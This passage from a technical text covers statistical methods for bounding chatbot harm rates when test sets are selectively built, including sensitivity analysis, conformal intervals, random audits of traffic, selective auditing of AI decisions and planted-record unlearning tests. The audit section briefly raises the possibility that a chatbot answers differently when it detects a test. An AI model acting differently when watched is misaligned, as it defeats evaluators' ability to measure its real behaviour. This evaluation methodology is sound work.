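Sensitivity analysis sets a limit on how strong hidden selection could be, instead of assuming there is none. Let G be the largest factor by which the chance of selection can differ between two cases in the same stratum. The true odds of harm are between the observed odds divided by G and the observed odds multiplied by G. In the chatbot's sensitive stratum, the observed odds are 0.102. With G = 5, the true odds are between 0.0204 and 0.51, so the harm rate is between 2 and 34 percent. With G = 10, the range is 1 to 51 percent.

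These ranges don't include sampling error, which can matter more. The earlier upper limit of 2.95 percent on the harm rate for ordinary prompts rises to 13 percent if hidden selection with G = 5 could also affect them, and these prompts make up 99 percent of traffic.

Aronow and Lee proposed a similar calculation in 2013 for outcomes measured on a scale. It finds the highest and lowest averages that any set of weights could produce if no weight is more than G times another. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, applied it to the mathematics scores of 847 Aymara students in Chile who took the national university entrance test. The students averaged 502 points. With G set to 9, the average could be anywhere from 410 to 591 if every Aymara student had taken the test. Assuming that scores in the whole population are symmetric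 around their average narrowed the range to between 426 and 578. Miratrix and colleagues note that such assumptions are less often available for yes-or-no outcomes, so they would rarely help with harm rates.

Facts about the whole population can narrow the range of possible estimates instead. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) does this with survey response rates and population averages of recorded features. For example, if a chatbot's developer knows that 30 percent of sensitive requests are in Spanish, it can rule out any set of weights that implies 60 percent.

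A tester can also ask how much hidden selection would overturn a conclusion. Suppose the developer will release the chatbot only if the harm rate on sensitive requests is below 15 percent. The observed rate of 9.3 percent passes, but the tester could no longer safely conclude that the true rate is below 15 percent if harmless requests might have been 1.73 times as likely as harmful ones to enter the test set. Jin and colleagues calculate a similar number, the Γ-value, for individual people. In data on a programme meant to change students' attitudes to learning, only 20 percent of students had a Γ-value above 1.05. For the other 80 percent, hidden selection that changed the odds of taking part by 5 percent was enough to explain away any evidence that the programme had helped them.

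### Conformal intervals with uncertain weights

Jin and colleagues extend weighted conformal prediction to cases where the tester knows only lower and upper limits for each importance weight.

1. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest.
2. For each position k, give the k smallest scores their lowest allowed weights. Give all the other cases, including the new one, their highest allowed weights.
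3. Use the first score at which the k smallest hold at least 1 − α of the total weight.

This assumes the worst arrangement of weights within the limits, so coverage is at least 1 − α whenever the true weights are within them. In a single stratum with G = 5, the lowest weight can be 1 and the highest 5, because only their ratio matters. With n calibration cases and a 90 percent target, the condition in step 3 becomes

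k / (k + 5(n + 1 − k)) ≥ 0.9.

With 99 calibration cases, the cutoff is the 98th smallest score instead of the 90th, and a finite interval requires at least 45 cases instead of nine. In the earlier complaint example, the worst replies were ten times as likely as the others to provoke a complaint. With that ratio, the company's 19 calibration replies would give an infinite interval, and it would need 90 for a finite one.

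Jin and colleagues' own limit, Γ, compares a case's odds of selection with the average odds for cases that have the same recorded features. The odds for two such cases can therefore differ by more than a factor of Γ, so a Γ of 5 allows more hidden selection than a G of 5. In simulations designed to be nearly the worst case for each Γ, their intervals reached the target coverage, while intervals that ignored hidden selection fell short. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) takes a related approach to shifts that depend on the outcome. It considers a range of possible shifts and lets each one change both the nonconformity scores and the calibration weights.

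### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Another option is to protect against every target distribution within a stated distance of the source, whatever caused the difference. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, do this for a family of distances. One of them, the chi-squared distance, is the average of (w − 1)² over the source, where w is the importance weight. If a cutoff covers a share β of cases in the source, the lowest possible coverage at distance ρ is

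β − √(ρβ(1 − β)).

The tester picks β so that this worst case is still 1 − α. The table shows what a 90 percent target requires.

| Distance ρ | Share of the source to cover | Calibration cases for a finite interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 96.1% | 25 |
| 1 | 99.2% | 118 |
| 99 | 99.99% | about 9,900 |

A shift from all traffic to sensitive requests alone has a distance of 99. A developer who knows about that shift needs only nine sensitive cases for a 90 percent interval. Using only the distance takes many more cases, because the interval must also hold for every other shift of the same size. Jin and colleagues make this comparison, and their limits allow a large known change in the mix of inputs alongside a small unknown change in outcomes.

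Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on new versions of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had assembled by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Ordinary 95 percent prediction sets still covered only 88 percent of the new CIFAR-10 images, and ordinary 90 percent sets covered 80 percent of the new ImageNet images. Their robust sets had higher coverage without being much larger.

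The result depends on choosing a suitable distance. In these tests, Cauchois and colleagues looked for large regions of the recorded features where coverage was poor, then chose a distance big enough to restore it there. This is sensible if future shifts resemble the variation already in the data, but hidden selection may leave no trace in the recorded features. Cauchois and colleagues call the "right" level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that as images became more corrupted, every method eventually lost coverage because the shift exceeded what it allowed for. Allowing for a larger shift produced larger prediction sets.

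### Justifying the limit

The best argument for a value of G comes from knowing how selection happened. For example, in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hormone might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. They concluded that the hormone would have to be so strongly associated with smoking that no such factor could reasonably exist. A developer could make this kind of argument if employees saved conversations under written rules and records showed how often they departed from those rules.

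The effects of recorded features on selection give a rough guide to how large G should be. Kawano and colleagues simulated a bias typical of opt-in online surveys, using selection rates that differed by a factor of 1.85, so a G of about 2 may be reasonable when people volunteer for ordinary reasons. That value would be hard to defend for red-team prompts. In the chatbot's test set, a sensitive prompt is about 890 times as likely to be included as one that is not sensitive, so an unrecorded feature could plausibly have a large effect on selection too.

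*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) uses a different limit, K, on the gap between the average of the selected cases and the average of the rest. If the sampling design is known, the tester can calculate how likely the gap is to stay within K. For example, if the company had drawn 900 of its 10,000 sensitive requests at random and the true harm rate were 2 percent, the gap would exceed one percentage point about 4 percent of the time. Deliberate selection can easily create a larger gap than chance would, so this calculation helps to identify values of K that are too small.

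Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If the developer would fix the chatbot at any harm rate above 1 percent, a range of 2 to 34 percent is narrow enough to justify the fix. If the threshold is 15 percent, the same range is too wide, and the developer needs data from a better source.

### A random audit of recorded traffic

Suppose the company draws 500 of the month's sensitive requests at random, and experts find harmful replies to 10 of them. The estimated harm rate is 2 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 3.6 percent. This is far more useful than the range of 2 to 34 percent from 900 selected prompts. Hidden causes of harm can't bias the audit, because a random number generator chose the requests. The replies also come from real use, so test detection can't have changed how the chatbot answered.

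The audit also shows how strong the hidden selection was. Its result, compared with the 9.3 percent in the saved conversations, implies that harmful requests were about five times as likely to be saved. The range is about 2.7 to 10.5 if we treat the 9.3 percent as exact. The company could use this range as a limit for later sets of saved conversations, as long as employees keep the same habits.

### Cases that nobody flagged

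Many companies review only the replies that an automatic filter flags, so they learn how often the flags are correct but not how many harmful replies the filter misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how misleading this can be, using a study of pay in which AI labeled job postings as remote. About 95 percent of the "remote" labels were correct when checked against the postings, but the estimated effect on pay was still nearly 40 percent too low because the AI had failed to label some remote jobs. The paper recommends checking unflagged cases too, and hiding the pay from reviewers, who might otherwise be quicker to call a well-paid job remote.

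Random checks of unflagged replies can take a lot of work when misses are rare. Suppose the chatbot's filter flags the 10,000 sensitive requests, and reviewers find all 200 harmful replies among them. They then check 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged replies at random and find none that are harmful. The 95 percent upper limit on the unflagged harm rate is 0.1 percent, which allows for up to 988 missed harmful replies. The filter may therefore have caught from 17 to 100 percent of the harmful replies.

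Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, aim to let at most a share α of an AI's errors go unreviewed. People review every AI decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and they check each remaining decision with a small probability γ. If a random check finds an error, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, where η is a step size. If the review of a decision below the threshold finds an error, the threshold falls by ηα.

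With α at 10 percent, γ at 5 percent and η at 0.01, an error found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.17, while one found by routine review lowers it by 0.001. The difference is so large because each error found by a random check stands for about 20 errors above the threshold, most of which nobody saw.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of unreviewed errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. They assume nothing about how the decisions arise, but they do assume that reviewers always recognise an error. In experiments that included screening harmful requests, the method met its target with less human review than the alternatives.

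The guarantee is much weaker for rare errors, as Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge. With the settings above, 12,000 errors would bring the difference down to 1 percentage point. With the 299 harmful replies the chatbot produces in a month, it could be as large as 40 points.

### Randomly planted training items

A company can't audit deletion requests that nobody has made yet, but it can strengthen the earlier planted-record test by choosing at random which records to plant. Suppose it writes 2,000 fictional personal records and adds a random half of them to the training data. Later it uses its unlearning method to remove them, then tries to extract all 2,000 from the model. If the method works as well as retraining, only chance determines how the extracted records split between planted and unused ones. If the company extracts 40 planted records and 10 unused ones, luck is a very unlikely explanation,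 because chance would produce a split at least this lopsided toward the planted records less than once in 80,000 tries.

*Hubble* (2025), a set of language models for studying memorisation, applies this idea on a larger scale. Its creators inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, each a random number of times, and the items assigned zero repetitions serve as a comparison group. Because items were included at random, no difference in style or date can reveal which ones the model saw. Researchers can also compare how well methods work on rarely and frequently repeated text.

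The test is exact only for the planted items. A real person's address may appear on dozens of websites next to their name, employer and relatives, which gives the model more ways to learn it or work it out. Fictional people don't appear on other websites like this unless the company invents those pages too. Choosing fictional records at random also doesn't reproduce how real people decide to request deletion.

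### Daily sampling at Pinterest

Random audits can work at scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year at the image-sharing platform Pinterest and estimates the share of all views that go to posts breaking a given policy. Across several policies, this share was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports, so reports alone would have been a poor guide to how often users saw such posts.

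The system samples posts at random, giving a higher probability to posts with more views or a higher risk score from an automatic model. A small minimum ensures that posts with low scores can still be drawn. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the estimate weights each one by the inverse of its sampling probability. The risk score therefore affects which posts the system examines but not which ones count as violations.

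Using risk scores increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, the system can typically detect a change of 5 to 6.5 percent in a policy's violation rate from one week to the next. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed right on average, but their confidence intervals widened by 63 percent. Relying too heavily on the score was worse, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

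As with the judges of red-team attacks, false alarms can make up much of the measured rate when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this with

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f),

where t is the share of violations that the model flags and f is the share of harmless posts that it flags. If t is 90 percent and f is 0.1 percent, a measured rate of 0.19 percent corresponds to a true rate of 0.10 percent. If f is actually 0.15 percent, the true rate is only 0.04 percent. Pinterest therefore has people check a random part of the same daily sample, since a more convenient set of posts could give the wrong f.

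### Where random audits fall short

Privacy is a greater obstacle for chatbots than for Pinterest, which labels posts it has already shown to other users. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical or legal secrets, and some customers may forbid anyone to read them. If users can opt out of review, hidden selection returns on a smaller scale. Suppose 20 percent of sensitive requests cannot be reviewed and an audit of the others finds a harm rate of 2 percent. If the odds of harm in the unreviewed requests differ from the odds in the others by at most a factor of five, the overall rate is between 1.7 and 3.5 percent, before sampling error. Sensitivity analysis is much more informative here because the audit covers most of the traffic.

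Cost limits what an audit can show about rare harms. Showing that the harm rate for ordinary requests is below 0.01 percent would require checking about 30,000 requests and finding no failures. People would have to do the checking, or an automated judge that almost never raises a false alarm. Pinterest reduces this problem for rare violations by using more labels or combining a week of samples.

An audit of past traffic can't measure harms that haven't occurred yet. A jailbreak that someone publishes next week isn't in last month's conversations, and users may start asking for things that an older model couldn't do. Sensitivity analysis doesn't solve this, because using any finite G means assuming that every kind of case had some chance of entering the sample.
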